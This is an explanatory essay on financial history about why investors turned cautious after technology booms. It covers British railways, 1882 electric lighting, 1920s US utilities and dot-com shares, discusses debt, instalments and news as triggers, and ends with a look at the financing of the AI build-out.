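# What turns investors and the public from exuberance to caution in technology booms

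## What risk appetite is and how the three booms ran

In a technology boom, investors put large sums into the companies that build or sell a new technology, at share prices that only large and distant profits could justify. Britain had one in railways in the 1840s and a short one in electric lighting in 1882. The United States had one in electric utilities in the 1920s and another in internet companies in the late 1990s. Each ended when investors stopped paying for uncertain profits that were years away, and shares in the new industry lost more than half their value. At times voters and lawmakers also stopped accepting the physical hazards of a new technology and wrote rules against them.

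Economists and historians disagree about what causes the change from exuberance to caution. Their explanations include debt, bad news about the technology, selling by well-informed investors, fear, political decisions and accidents. The boom in AI companies of 2025 and 2026 has made the question practical, because a loss of enthusiasm among investors might make stricter rules on AI easier to pass.

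### Risk appetite, risk aversion and public risk tolerance

Practitioners use the term "risk appetite" too loosely for the study of booms. CFA Institute's *New Vistas in Risk Profiling*, a guide for financial advisers, notes that a client's willingness to take risk is called risk attitude, risk tolerance, risk aversion or risk appetite, often ambiguously. In corporate risk management, "risk appetite" has no commonly accepted definition, according to Hillson and Murray-Webster's *Using risk appetite and risk attitude to support appropriate risk-taking*.

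Risk aversion is a personal taste, measured by how much expected return someone gives up to avoid a known gamble. A coin toss that pays £200 or nothing is worth £100 on average. Someone who would rather have £80 for certain gives up £20 to avoid the toss, and a more risk-averse person would give up more. Risk appetite is broader. It is investors' willingness to hold risky assets at a given expected return, and it depends on their risk aversion, their wealth, the constraints on them and how risky the world looks. If the person offered the coin toss begins to fear for her job, her risk aversion may not change, but she already carries a new risk and will want a higher expected return before she puts her savings into shares.

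*Measuring investors' risk appetite*, a Bank of England working paper (Gai and Vause, 2005), defines risk appetite as the inverse of the price of risk, which is the extra expected return that investors require for each unit of risk they hold. The risk premium on a particular share is the price of risk multiplied by the quantity of risk in that share. That quantity depends partly on when the share pays. Investors require a premium to hold a share that pays well when they are already prosperous and poorly when they are poor.

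Under some simplifying assumptions about preferences and consumption, the price of risk comes to

price of risk = risk aversion × variance of consumption growth

If risk aversion stays fixed while the standard deviation of expected consumption growth rises from 2% to 3%, the variance rises from 0.0004 to 0.0009. The price of risk becomes 2.25 times as high, and risk appetite falls by more than half. Gai and Vause expect most swings in market mood to happen this way because they regard risk aversion as a personal trait that rarely changes. They also concede that simple models like this predict much smaller risk premiums than real markets show, so the formula is more useful for understanding the logic than for measurement.

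Public risk tolerance is how much danger from a technology voters and lawmakers accept before they demand limits. It differs from risk appetite in the people and harms involved, though the two are easy to confuse because both can seem to fall when a boom ends. An investor stands to lose money, but chose the exposure and expects a return for it. A family living beside a railway line may be injured, may have had no say and usually receives nothing for bearing the danger. Investors can also act on a change of mind within minutes by selling, while voters need elections, inquiries and statutes. A shareholder may even be content with a hazard that harms other people.

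Investors can lose their appetite for an industry's shares without the public turning against its product, as the British railways illustrate. Railway shares lost most of their value in the five years after 1845, yet Campbell (2010), in *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'*, found that the companies' receipts from traffic kept growing through the second half of the decade. People were still buying tickets, though that is only weak evidence of what they thought about safety. Whether a collapse in demand for shares can make the public less tolerant of hazards has to be tested with other evidence.

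### Regime shifts, vulnerabilities and triggers

A regime shift is an abrupt change in risk appetite or public risk tolerance that persists after the event that set it off. A bad week on the stock exchange does not qualify if investors return a month later. Nobody can know at the time whether the change will persist. Bierman, a Cornell University scholar, writes in a history of the 1929 Wall Street crash that many expert economists believed the financial crisis had ended by December, two months after the crash. The Standard and Poor's composite index rose from 21.45 at the end of 1929 to 25.92 in April 1930. An observer that month could reasonably have called the crash a dip, but by 1932 American stocks had lost nearly 90% of their value.

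A vulnerability is the condition that makes a fall possible, and a trigger is the event that starts it. In Bierman's account of 1929, the vulnerability was an electric utility sector loaded with debt, and the trigger was a run of bad news about utility regulation. The same news might have done little to a less indebted industry. Triggers are hard to identify, even from newspapers of the time. After prices dropped 4.6% on October 23, 1929, *The New York Times* complained that there had been hardly any news that gave people a reason to sell.

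### Why a falling price does not reveal its cause

A share is a claim on future dividends, the payments that a company makes to its shareholders. Investors value a pound due next year below a pound today, and a doubtful pound lower still. The discount rate is the yearly return they require, by which they scale future profits down to a present price. If dividends grow at a constant rate for ever, and the discount rate is higher than that growth rate, the sum of all the scaled-down dividends is

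price = next year's dividend / (discount rate − growth rate)

A share with a dividend of 1, a discount rate of 8% and dividend growth of 6% a year is priced at 1 / (0.08 − 0.06), or 50. If investors become more cautious and require a return of 9%, the price falls to 1 / 0.03, or 33.3. It falls by the same amount if they are no more cautious but learn that dividends will grow by only 5% a year. In both cases the share loses a third of its value and the dividend yield (the dividend divided by the price) rises from 2% to 3%, so someone who sees only prices and current dividends cannot tell whether investors have become more cautious or now expect slower growth.

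The same arithmetic explains why shares in a promising industry fall so far when the discount rate rises. At a rate of 8%, a company whose dividends grow by 2% a year has a price of 16.7. If the rate rises to 9%, the price falls to 14.3, a loss of 14%, compared with 33% for the fast-growing company.

Victorian investors had a version of this formula, with growth set to zero. Campbell quotes an anonymous 1845 pamphlet, the *Short and Sure Guide to Railway Speculation*, which valued a railway share paying £6 a year at £150 and one paying £10 at £250 when the interest rate was 4%. It added that a buyer would want a higher yield in proportion to any doubt about the dividend. Enough doubt to raise the required yield from 4% to 5% would have cut the £150 share to £120. A firm expectation that the dividend would be £4.80 would have had the same effect, even if buyers had become no more cautious.

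Actual railway yields are ambiguous in the same way. In Campbell's data, the dividend yield on established lines rose from 3.3% in February 1844 to 7.3% in October 1848. Investors may have grown more fearful. They may also have correctly foreseen that dividends would fall. Dividends peaked at 7.2% of paid-in capital in July 1847 and were down to 2.9% by the end of 1850.

Even a proven rise in the discount rate could have causes other than a loss of risk appetite. The rate consists of the return on safe assets, such as government bonds, plus a risk premium. It can rise because interest rates have risen, because a particular share has come to look riskier, or because investors want more return for each unit of risk. Only the last of these, a higher price of risk, is a loss of risk appetite in Gai and Vause's sense.

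Comparing industries can help show whether risk appetite has changed, because the price of risk is common to all assets and a change in it should move otherwise unrelated prices together. Gai and Vause cite the devaluation of the Thai baht in July 1997, after which investors cut their holdings across many emerging markets and borrowing costs rose in Latin America and emerging Europe by more than conditions there could explain. The fall in railway shares was much less widespread. Campbell's index of established railways fell by 58% between August 1845 and the end of 1850, while an index of twenty large non-railway companies, such as banks, canals and docks, fell by about 10%. A general loss of risk appetite should have lowered the second index by more than that, so much of the railway fall needs an explanation particular to railways. The comparison cannot separate gloom about railway dividends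 from a belief that railways had become especially risky to own.

### Measures of risk appetite

The most direct way to measure risk appetite is to survey investors about how much risk they are taking or would take. Their answers may not match their trades. An investor who reports selling shares may have become less willing to take risk, but she may also expect lower profits or need the cash. The CFA Institute guide separates a client's willingness to take risk from the ability to take it, and answers to questions about behaviour reflect both.

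Credit spreads are the extra interest that risky borrowers pay over safe ones. They are available daily and reflect decisions made with real money. But part of the spread only covers expected defaults, and that part grows in any recession, even if lenders are as willing as ever to bear risk. *The Time Variation in Risk Appetite and Uncertainty* (Bekaert, Engstrom and Xu, 2021) uses a model of share and bond prices to produce separate daily measures of risk aversion and economic uncertainty. It finds that credit spreads are highly correlated with the uncertainty measure.

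Researchers can also estimate risk appetite from option prices. An option on a share index can insure against a fall, so its price depends partly on how turbulent investors expect the market to be. The Chicago Board Options Exchange uses the prices of options on large American shares to calculate the VIX, a measure of expected volatility over the next thirty days. The VIX combines a forecast of turbulence with the extra amount people pay for protection against it. Subtracting a statistical forecast leaves that extra amount, known as the variance risk premium, which Bekaert and colleagues found very informative about risk aversion. But the VIX covers the whole market and a single month, whereas the case for a new technology usually rests on one industry's profits many years away.

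Gai and Vause's own measure compares the probabilities implied by option prices, calculated as if investors were indifferent to risk, with an estimate of the probabilities investors have in mind. Suppose investors put the chance of a crash at 10%, while option prices imply 20%. The ratio of the implied probability to the one investors believe is then 2 for a crash and 0.89 for no crash. The more these ratios differ, the more investors are paying for safety in bad times. The price of risk is proportional to the variance of the ratio, which is 0.11 here. If option prices implied 30% while beliefs stayed at 10%, the variance would be 0.44, and risk appetite, the inverse of the price of risk, would be a quarter of what it was. Applied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, the measure moves within a fairly narrow range in normal times and drops sharply in crises.

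The weak point of Gai and Vause's measure is its second set of probabilities. They cannot observe what investors believe, so they estimate it with a statistical model fitted to share returns since 1920. If investors learn something that past returns do not contain, such as that a new machine works badly, they become more pessimistic but the model's probabilities stay the same. The measure then shows a fall in risk appetite when investors have only responded to bad news. Bekaert and colleagues also rely on a model, and in theirs risk aversion varies from day to day, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is a nearly fixed personal taste. Their figure may be better understood as an average across investors, weighted by how much money each has in the market. That average rises when bold investors lose money, even if no individual's risk aversion has changed.

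Gai and Vause's series on investors' risk appetite begins in 1983, and no comparable series exists for the railways, the lighting companies or the utilities. For those booms, historians have prices, dividends and the sums companies raised. None of these financial measures captures the public's tolerance for risk; polls, votes and statutes provide the evidence for that.

### The record of the booms

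The railway figures come from an index of new and established companies in Campbell and Turner's *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (2012). For electric lighting, Kennedy and Delargy's *The False Start* (2025) follows the Anglo-American Brush company, which held the rights to a leading arc-lamp system, and its licensee Hammond. Their earlier working paper, *Shorting the Future* (2011), contains the fuller price series. The economist Irving Fisher's *The Stock Market Crash – and After* (1930) includes an index of American utility shares, but the book came out before the market reached bottom. The figures for later years come from Novel Investor's *1929 Crash*, a blog post and a less reliable source, and imply a fall of roughly 84% by 1932. Schultz's *Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares* (2006) tracks 456 internet companies through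 the crash of spring 2000. Nearly all of them traded on the Nasdaq, and the table uses the Nasdaq Composite index for the final low.

| Boom | Start of rise | Peak | Trough | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1843–50 | 1843 | August 8, 1845 | April 19, 1850 | 66% |
| British electric lighting, 1882 | April 1882 (steep rise) | June 1882 | Early 1884 (Brush) | 75% (Hammond) and 80% (Brush) by end of 1882; 93% by 1884 (Brush, market value) |
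| US electric utilities, 1920s | 1924 | Early September 1929 | 1932 | 43% by mid-November 1929; roughly 84% by 1932 |
| US internet shares, 1995–2002 | Steep rise from September 1998 | March 10, 2000 | October 2002 (Nasdaq) | 58% by April 17, 2000; 78% by October 2002 (Nasdaq) |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. Schultz gave every company equal weight, regardless of size. The lighting row covers two companies, whose shareholders also had to pay further instalments on their shares as prices fell. Utility indexes of the 1920s often mixed industries. According to Global Financial Data's *A Brief History of the Dow Jones Utility Average*, that index began with telephone and gas companies among its members. The fall in utilities was also part of a broader decline. Over the ten weeks of 1929 in which they lost 43%, Fisher's industrial shares lost 38% and his railroad shares 26%.

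Share prices rose as unevenly as they fell. Campbell calculates that established British railways gained 72% in the two and a half years to August 1845, while Quinn and Turner (2020) report in *Democratising Speculation* that railway shares in general more than doubled. Among electrical companies, Brush rose by about 220% and Hammond by 480% in about two months of 1882. Internet shares returned about 950% in the year and a half to February 2000. New ventures also multiplied. Promoters brought 63 railway applications to Parliament in 1843, 199 in 1844 and another 562 by the end of 1845. In 1882, the British public put £2.2 million in cash into 39 electrical ventures.

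Any explanation of the turn has to account for why investors changed their minds when they did, after prices had looked high to many people for months. Railway shares peaked almost two years before railway dividends did. American utility shares fell sharply in October 1929, when reported business conditions were still good.

Any explanation also has to account for the speed of the declines, which varied widely. Internet shares lost 58% in just over five weeks, with drops of more than 10% on three days. In the formula, a share loses 58% of its value when the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate widens from 2 percentage points to about 4.8. That would be a modest revision for one investor, but it is strange for a whole market to make it in five weeks. The railway index, by contrast, stayed near its peak for two months and had fallen 18% by the end of November 1845. Shares in established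 lines then held steady through 1846 before declining for years.

An explanation of the turn to caution also has to account for why caution lasted. When Brush went back to the London Stock Exchange for money in May 1887, it offered 5,000 shares at half their original face value, and investors took 1,354. Distrust of one badly run company might explain that result, but funding was low across the British electrical industry. In the decade after 1882, according to Kennedy and Delargy's working paper, the industry rarely raised even a fifth of the 1882 amount in a year. Investors remained cautious even though the technology was improving throughout that decade.

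## How debt and instalment payments make a boom fragile

Investors who have borrowed, or who have promised further payments on their shares, may have to sell when prices fall, while those who owe nothing can wait. Each forced sale lowers the price for everyone in the same position. Debt could therefore explain why prices fall quickly even when opinions of the technology have changed only a little. It could also lower measured risk appetite, because bold investors tend to borrow most and so lose most when prices drop.

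### Hedge, speculative and Ponzi borrowers

The American economist Hyman Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, classified borrowers by how well their income covers their debt payments. A hedge borrower can pay both interest and principal from the cash its business brings in. A speculative borrower can pay the interest but not the principal, so it needs a new loan when the old one falls due. A Ponzi borrower has to borrow more or sell assets even to pay the interest. The name comes from Charles Ponzi, a swindler who paid early investors with money from later ones, but a company can be a Ponzi borrower without committing fraud.

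Suppose a company has a yearly cash flow of 7 and a debt of 100 due in five years. At an interest rate of 5%, it pays 5 in the first year and has 2 left over. Even if it uses every surplus to reduce the debt, it will still owe about 89 at the end of the fifth year and need to refinance, which makes it a speculative borrower. At 8%, the first year's interest would be 8, and the company would be a Ponzi borrower from the start, adding each year's shortfall to its debt. A rise to 8% when it refinances would have nearly the same effect, even if the business hadn't changed, because the interest on 89 would be slightly more than 7.

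Higher rates also reduce what the company is worth. A steady income of 7 a year is worth 140 when investors discount it at 5%, but only 87.5 at 8%. With a debt of 100, the owners' stake falls from 40 to nothing, and selling the whole business would no longer repay the lender in full. The length of the loan also matters, because with 26 years to repay at 5%, the same company could clear its debt out of its 7 a year, which would make it a hedge borrower.

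Minsky argued that an economy tends to be stable when most borrowers are hedge borrowers, and tends to amplify any disturbance when many are speculative and Ponzi borrowers. He also argued that long prosperity moves an economy from stability to instability. He described bankers as merchants of debt who profit by lending more and by inventing new kinds of loan. In good years even stretched borrowers pay on time, and a lender who insists on a wide margin of safety loses business to less cautious lenders.

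In the simplest version of Minsky's model, total profits equal total investment, because one company's capital spending is another's revenue. With the government included, profits equal investment plus the government deficit. Companies can therefore pay their old debts only while new investment continues, and they keep investing because they and their bankers expect others to do the same. The boom can end without an outside shock, although Minsky described one likely trigger. If a central bank tightens credit to stop inflation, speculative borrowers become Ponzi borrowers, existing Ponzi borrowers lose their wealth, and companies short of cash sell assets into a falling market.

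The theory is about whole economies, and it deals more with companies' debts than with those of people who buy shares. It predicts that fragility will build up in calm years, but not when the break will come.

### Falling collateral and forced sales

A second theory concerns borrowing by asset buyers. Leverage is the ratio of an asset's value to the money the buyer has put in herself. The Yale economist Geanakoplos (2010) argues that leverage causes bubbles, that raising interest rates cannot stop it, and that governments have to manage it directly.

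Suppose an investor buys shares worth 100 with 20 of her own money and 80 borrowed from a lender who requires her stake to be at least 20% of the shares' value. If the shares fall by 10% to 90, she still owes 80, so her stake halves to 10, or about 11% of their value. The lender then makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral. If she has neither, she must sell shares worth 40 and repay that much of the loan to bring her stake back to 20%. If the lender also becomes nervous and raises the required stake to 40%, she must sell 65 instead. Her sales push the price down further and expose other borrowers to the same demand.

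Easy credit also lets a small group of optimists buy most of the shares, so their opinion sets the price. When they lose their money or their credit, the shares pass to people who never valued them so highly, and the price can fall a long way even if nobody's opinion has changed.

The news that starts such a cycle matters more for the uncertainty it creates among lenders than for how bad it is. When a company announces a loss of unknown size, lenders have reason to protect themselves against a much larger one, so they demand more collateral just as its value is falling. Announcing a definite loss may remove that uncertainty.

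### Railway shares on instalments

Shareholders in British railway companies of the 1840s were leveraged because they had bought their shares on instalments. The companies did not borrow heavily. *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation*, by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2024), reports that Parliament allowed them to raise up to a quarter of their capital in loans, and that loans made up 23% of railway capital in 1850.

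A buyer of shares in a new railway paid a deposit and promised the rest, which the directors would call for in instalments as construction advanced. Suppose she has paid £2 on a £20 share, and a fully paid share would sell for £20. Her stake is worth £2. If the value of the line rises by 10%, a fully paid share would be worth £22. She still owes £18, so her stake is worth £4, double what she paid. If the value of the line falls by 10%, her stake is worth nothing, and the company can still demand the £18. After a 20% fall, she owes £2 more than a fully paid share would be worth.

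It was unclear whether she could walk away. Under an Act of 1845, a company could sue for a call that was two months overdue, or it could declare the share forfeit and eventually resell it. Some earlier companies had preferred forfeiture. The Cheltenham and Great Western had issued 7,500 shares, but only 5,693 remained by 1843. Campbell's *Bubbles and Leverage* (2010) examined records of unpaid calls from August 1848. On three of its four definitions of default, shareholders failed to pay significantly more often when the call exceeded what the share would be worth afterwards. Some evidently treated a partly paid share as an option, with the deposit as the most they could lose.

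At the end of 1845, the 186 new railways listed in London had shares with a total face value of £158.0 million, of which investors had paid £15.6 million, or about a tenth. The unpaid £142.4 million was nearly three times the national government's yearly budget, which Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, puts at about £50 million.

Instalments also made modest gains look spectacular. In 1845 people who subscribed to a new railway and sold on the first day of trading made 107% more than the railway index on average. Campbell calculates that they would have made about 7% at the same prices if they had paid for the shares in full. At their highest, the new shares traded at 2.74 times the money paid in, but at no more than 1.18 times their full cost, including instalments not yet paid. He therefore doubts that leverage made the new shares much too expensive.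 Promoters met the extra demand by issuing more shares. In a later article, *Deriving the railway mania* (2013), Campbell argues that partly paid shares allowed investors to finance many schemes at once. Leverage did more to increase the number of half-funded lines than to raise share prices.

### From the rate rise of 1845 to the crisis of 1847

On October 16, 1845, the Bank of England raised its discount rate, the rate at which it lent against short-term commercial bills, from 2.5% to 3%. The Spectator's *Money Market* column that week reported that holders of railway shares began selling as soon as the notice appeared, though most prices had recovered by the following afternoon. But a week later The Spectator reported that Great Western shares had dropped by £20 and that the market had expected another rate rise. By November 22, it reported, much railway scrip, the paper representing shares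 in new lines, had no buyers.

The rate rise is a plausible trigger because the railway index had stayed near its August peak until about then. The New York Fed, in a history of the period, also dates the long decline from the Bank's decision. But the return on safe long-term assets hardly moved. The price of consols, which were perpetual British government bonds, slipped from about 97 to about 95 between mid-October and late November. A change of that size would have taken only a few per cent off railway shares, which had lost 18% since August. The Bank's decision may have had more effect as a warning about credit. Many shareholders would need to borrow to meet the calls on their shares, and they now had reason to fear that loans would be expensive or unobtainable.

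Odlyzko writes that the desire to dampen railway speculation was a considerable part of the Bank's motive, but The Spectator understood at the time that the directors were responding more to high interest rates in Germany and elsewhere on the Continent, which threatened to draw gold out of London.

Most of the calls came between 1846 and 1848, so the payments themselves cannot have caused the peak of August 1845. But investors could see them coming. On July 30, nine days before the peak, *The Times* warned that shareholders would one day face more calls than they could pay. The calls did depress prices when they arrived. Campbell examined 971 of them and found that a share lost an average of 9.7% against the railway index in the week of its call. Over a five-week window the loss was 4.7%, which suggests that part of the fall reflected a temporary shortage of cash.

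The 9.7% may understate the pressure on railway shares as a whole, because shareholders who sold one railway's shares to pay another's calls would have pulled down the index as well. But any change in the value of a line causes a larger percentage change in the price of its partly paid shares. If a share trades at £4 with £18 still to pay, the market values the fully paid share at £22, and a 9.7% fall is about £0.39, less than 2% of that value. The weekly losses were painful for the holders without implying a collapse in what people thought the railways were worth. They had their effect because they kept recurring. Campbell quotes *The Economist* of October 1848, which described "constantly an increasing number of sellers, and a constantly diminishing number of buyers".

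The commercial crisis of 1847 had other origins. As the New York Fed describes it, harvests failed in England and Ireland in 1846, and Britain paid for imported food with gold from the Bank of England. An Act of 1844 tied the Bank's new notes to its gold and government debt, so in April 1847 the Bank raised its interest rate and restricted lending. The next harvest then looked good and grain prices fell, which hurt merchants who had agreed to buy at high prices. More than fifty corn merchants failed in August and September. In October several banks failed or stopped paying depositors, and the Bank's reserve, which had been £8 million in January, fell below £2 million. On October 25 the government authorised the Bank to issue notes without gold behind them, and confidence returned.

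Railway construction had helped to make money scarce. It absorbed 6.7% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1847, and a parliamentary committee counted it among the causes of the crisis. Yet construction continued at only a slightly lower rate in 1848. Odlyzko concludes that investors still expected large profits. Their earlier promises to pay probably mattered too, since a shareholder who owed £18 on a share still had to pay it after interest rates rose.

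Odlyzko also rejects the belief, common among shareholders at the time, that calls were the main reason for the long slide and that prices would rebound once construction stopped. The lines cost about 50% more to build than expected, brought in 30 to 40% less revenue, and spent about half of that revenue on running costs instead of the expected 40%. Together, assuming a 35% revenue shortfall, these figures imply a return on capital of little more than a third of the forecast. Railway shares fell by a similar proportion, losing about two thirds of their value. The match is partly luck, because the share index also included old lines, but the low return can account for most of the final loss without debt. Instalments better explain when the distress came and how many shareholders had to sell as prices fell.

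The next British railway mania, in the 1860s, continued even though short-term interest rates repeatedly reached levels that hurt ordinary businesses. Odlyzko (2024), in *Bagehot's giant bubble failure*, attributes this to promoters who could afford high interest because they paid it with other people's money. A Ponzi borrower can tolerate almost any rate as long as new lenders keep appearing. However, the Bank of England was not trying to deflate the mania, so the episode does not show what a determined central bank could have done.

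### Insull and the holding-company pyramid

In the American utility boom of the 1920s, the companies themselves owed much of the debt. A holding company owns shares of other companies and may have no other business. Utility promoters stacked holding companies, and each company borrowed to buy the common shares of the one below it. Common shareholders receive whatever remains after bondholders are paid their interest and preferred shareholders their fixed dividend.

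Suppose a power company has assets of 100 and earns 6 a year on them. It has raised 50 from bonds at 5%, 25 from preferred shares at 6% and 25 from common shares. It pays 2.5 to the bondholders and 1.5 to the preferred shareholders, which leaves 2 for the common shareholders. A holding company buys all the common shares for 25, which it raises in the same proportions and at the same rates. A second holding company then buys the first one's common shares in the same way.

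| Company | Cost of its common shares | Left for common shareholders in a normal year | After a 10% fall in the power company's earnings | After a 15% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | 25.00 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| Lower holding company | 6.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Upper holding company | 1.56 | 0.75 | 0.15 | Nothing, and it cannot pay its bond interest in full |

The owner at the top invests 1.56, controls assets of 100 and earns 48% a year on the investment. A 10% fall in the power company's earnings reduces the top owner's earnings by 80%. A 15% fall causes the upper holding company to default, even though the power company still earns about twice the interest it owes on its own bonds.

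Samuel Insull, who had built up Chicago's electricity supply, ran the best-known pyramid of this kind. In 1928 and 1929 he added two investment companies, Insull Utility Investments and Corporation Securities, to hold large stakes in his utilities and stop Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland financier who had been buying the shares, from taking control. In 1930 Insull bought Eaton out for about $56 million, much of it borrowed. The investment companies pledged their utility shares to banks as collateral. When share prices fell in 1931, the banks asked for more collateral, until the companies had nothing left to pledge. In April 1932 receivers took over both investment companies and Middle West Utilities, Insull's largest holding company. The main operating companies in Chicago stayed solvent and kept supplying power.

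The failure of Insull's companies fits both theories. They needed new loans to replace old ones, as speculative borrowers do, and their collateral lost value just when they needed it to borrow. But utility shares had crashed in the autumn of 1929, more than two years before the companies went into receivership, so the loans did not start the decline. The debt wiped out the holding companies at the top of the business, though its power stations still made money. In 1935 Congress passed a law against such pyramids of holding companies.

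### Evidence from many countries

Individual failures cannot show how often debt matters, because historians tend to study the booms that ended badly. *Learning from history* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) uses data on stock market volatility, the size of price fluctuations, for 60 countries and up to 211 years. Long periods of unusually low volatility predicted banking crises and preceded rapid growth in credit and in the leverage of the financial system. The level of volatility on its own did not predict crises. This is good evidence for Minsky's claim that calm encourages people to take on debt. The long record matters because anyone with hindsight can find a measure that would have predicted a single known crisis, as the Federal Reserve (2018) observes in a note on the research.

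A banking crisis is different from a collapse in one industry's shares, and the pattern is less clear for shares. *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2016), an earlier version of the work, found that both high and low volatility made stock market crises more likely, so low volatility would not be a distinctive warning for shareholders.

In *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor used share and house prices from 17 countries since 1870 to compare bubbles that coincided with rapid credit growth with those that did not. After prices fell, recessions were deeper and recoveries slower if credit had fuelled the bubble, especially in housing. This finding is about damage to the economy, so a boom without much credit may end just as suddenly for its shareholders while doing less harm to everyone else.

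### The dot-com crash and the Federal Reserve

Investors borrowed relatively little against their shares during the internet boom. In March 2000 Americans owed about $280 billion on such loans, less than 2% of the value of American shares. In the autumn of 1929, loans to stockbrokers were roughly a tenth of the value of shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Yet internet shares fell much faster than utility or railway shares had in earlier crashes. Despite the low average, shareholders in particular internet companies may have borrowed heavily, but it is hard to blame so sudden a crash mainly on margin calls.

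Telecommunications companies, by contrast, had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable and buy licences for mobile networks. Odlyzko puts the cost of the American long-distance fibre networks and of the European licences at about $100 billion each. Equipment makers added to the debt by lending to their customers. Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, had promised about $8 billion of such finance by 2000, and it lost both money and sales when customers such as the network operator Winstar failed in 2001. Global Crossing and WorldCom, the two most prominent failures, collapsed in 2002. Telecom debt helps to explain why the slump lasted and why it spread to lenders and suppliers, but these failures came too late to explain why the market turned in March 2000.

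The Federal Reserve's interest rate rises are another possible trigger. Between June 1999 and May 2000, the Fed raised its target for the overnight rate six times, from 4.75% to 6.5%. The first four rises came before the market peaked on March 10, 2000, and the Nasdaq Composite gained nearly 90% between the first rise and the peak. The fifth came eleven days after the peak, when prices were already falling.

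The Federal Reserve's interest rate rises also did not bring down internet shares by raising the discount rate on distant profits. The yield on ten-year government bonds, which is the safe part of that rate, fell from an average of about 6.7% in January 2000 to 6.3% in March and 6.0% in April, while internet shares collapsed. The Federal Reserve may still have contributed by making investors expect slower growth, or by making it harder for indebted telecom companies to refinance. Those effects could take months to appear, so they fit the long decline of 2001 and 2002 better than the five weeks in which internet companies lost most of their value.

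### Who owes what in the AI build-out

In late 2026, the AI build-out depends on long-term spending commitments, borrowing, and chip makers' investments in their own customers. The agreements that set this pattern were made in autumn 2025. The largest cloud companies, including Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, were then paying for most of their data centres from the profits of their existing businesses. Such companies are hedge borrowers. If their AI projects failed, their shareholders could lose a great deal, but the companies could still repay their lenders.

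Financing data centres through separate companies is closer to speculative finance. In October 2025 Meta and funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, formed a joint venture to develop a $27 billion data-centre campus in Louisiana. Meta leases the buildings for an initial four years, but the bonds that finance the project run for more than twenty. The bondholders therefore depend on Meta renewing the leases or, if it leaves, on its guarantee to cover part of any loss in the buildings' value.

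The developers of AI models have promised to spend much more than they earn. In November 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or an average of $175 billion a year. He expected revenue to be running at a little over $20 billion a year by that December. A company in this position has to raise new money to meet its commitments, much as a Ponzi borrower does. However, it can raise a good part of the money by selling shares, which carry no interest and never fall due. Its commitments also resemble the unpaid instalments on railway shares, because they allow construction to start long before all the money has been raised. They may be easier to renegotiate than a railway call. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030.

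Chip makers have financed some of the demand for their own products. In September 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that a $30 billion purchase of shares would replace that plan. AMD, a rival, offered OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing as OpenAI installed AMD's chips. A supplier that invests in its customers risks losing the investment and the sales together, as Lucent did. But because the investment is in shares, the customer owes no interest on it, and a bad year need not push the customer into default.

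Loans secured by chips are the financing arrangement most exposed to a leverage cycle. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, has borrowed billions of dollars against its chips and customer contracts. Chips lose value as better ones arrive, and a lender who doubts their resale price will lend less against them. If several companies had to sell chips at once to repay their loans, the fall in price would also reduce the value of other companies' chips, even if those companies' customers were still paying.

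## How news about the technology turns prices

News about the technology might explain why investors first decided that the shares were worth less. Debt and unpaid instalments do not explain this, though they can make a fall in prices steeper. Two accounts of how such news ends a boom make opposite predictions about profits. In the first, investors buy at prices that assume recent growth will continue, profits disappoint them, and prices fall along with profits. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) proposed the second, in which the technology succeeds, its success makes shares in it riskier to own, and prices fall while profits are still rising.

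### Railway receipts and dividends after 1845

Investors had good reason for optimism early in the British railway boom. Between 1843 and 1846, passenger receipts on the ten largest railways rose by 41% and goods receipts by 42%, according to *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012). The mileage of the largest lines grew by only 25%, so receipts per mile rose by about 13%. Between 1847 and 1850, receipts rose by another 44%, but mileage rose by 110%, so receipts per mile fell by almost a third. The longer network cost more to run, and the companies had issued new shares to build it, which left a smaller dividend for each share.

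An investor in 1845 could thus have forecast the growth of traffic correctly and still have lost heavily, because the bad news was about how many miles of line would share that traffic. Odlyzko's figures, which show that the new lines cost more and earned less than their promoters had forecast, fit this explanation. Recent history had also encouraged investors to hold on through bad periods. A railway boom in the mid-1830s had collapsed too, but lines begun in it went on to do well, and by the mid-1840s it looked like a great investment success.

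Railway share prices moved ahead of dividends throughout the boom and the decline. This does not fit the simplest version of extrapolation, in which investors bid up a share after its dividend rises and mark it down after its dividend falls. Campbell argues instead that investors were short-sighted. Companies whose shares were expensive relative to their dividends generally raised those dividends faster over the next few years, but there was little sign of faster growth after that. Investors therefore seem to have known something about dividend growth in the next few years but very little about growth beyond that.

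Short-sighted forecasts can make prices peak well before dividends do. Suppose a railway has just paid a dividend of £5 a share. Investors require a return of 5%, can foresee dividends two years ahead, and assume that the second year's dividend will continue for ever. They correctly expect £5.50 and then £6, so they pay about £119.50 a share. A year later the £5.50 arrives as expected, but they now foresee a drop to £4 the year after next. The price falls to about £82, a loss of 31%, although the dividend has just risen and is about to rise again.

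Campbell also tested whether investors overpaid for railways compared with other companies. For each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, he compared the dividend yields of about 42 companies, allowing for their size and risk. Railways looked significantly overpriced in 80 of those weeks. When he also allowed for dividend growth over the next several years, the overpricing disappeared. He concludes that investors priced railways consistently with other assets, given what they expected.

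The test favors investors because it assumes they foresaw dividend growth that Campbell knew only from later records. Investors who bought railway shares purely out of enthusiasm, and happened to be right for two or three years, would have produced the same result. The comparison also leaves out newly promoted lines, which had no dividends to compare.

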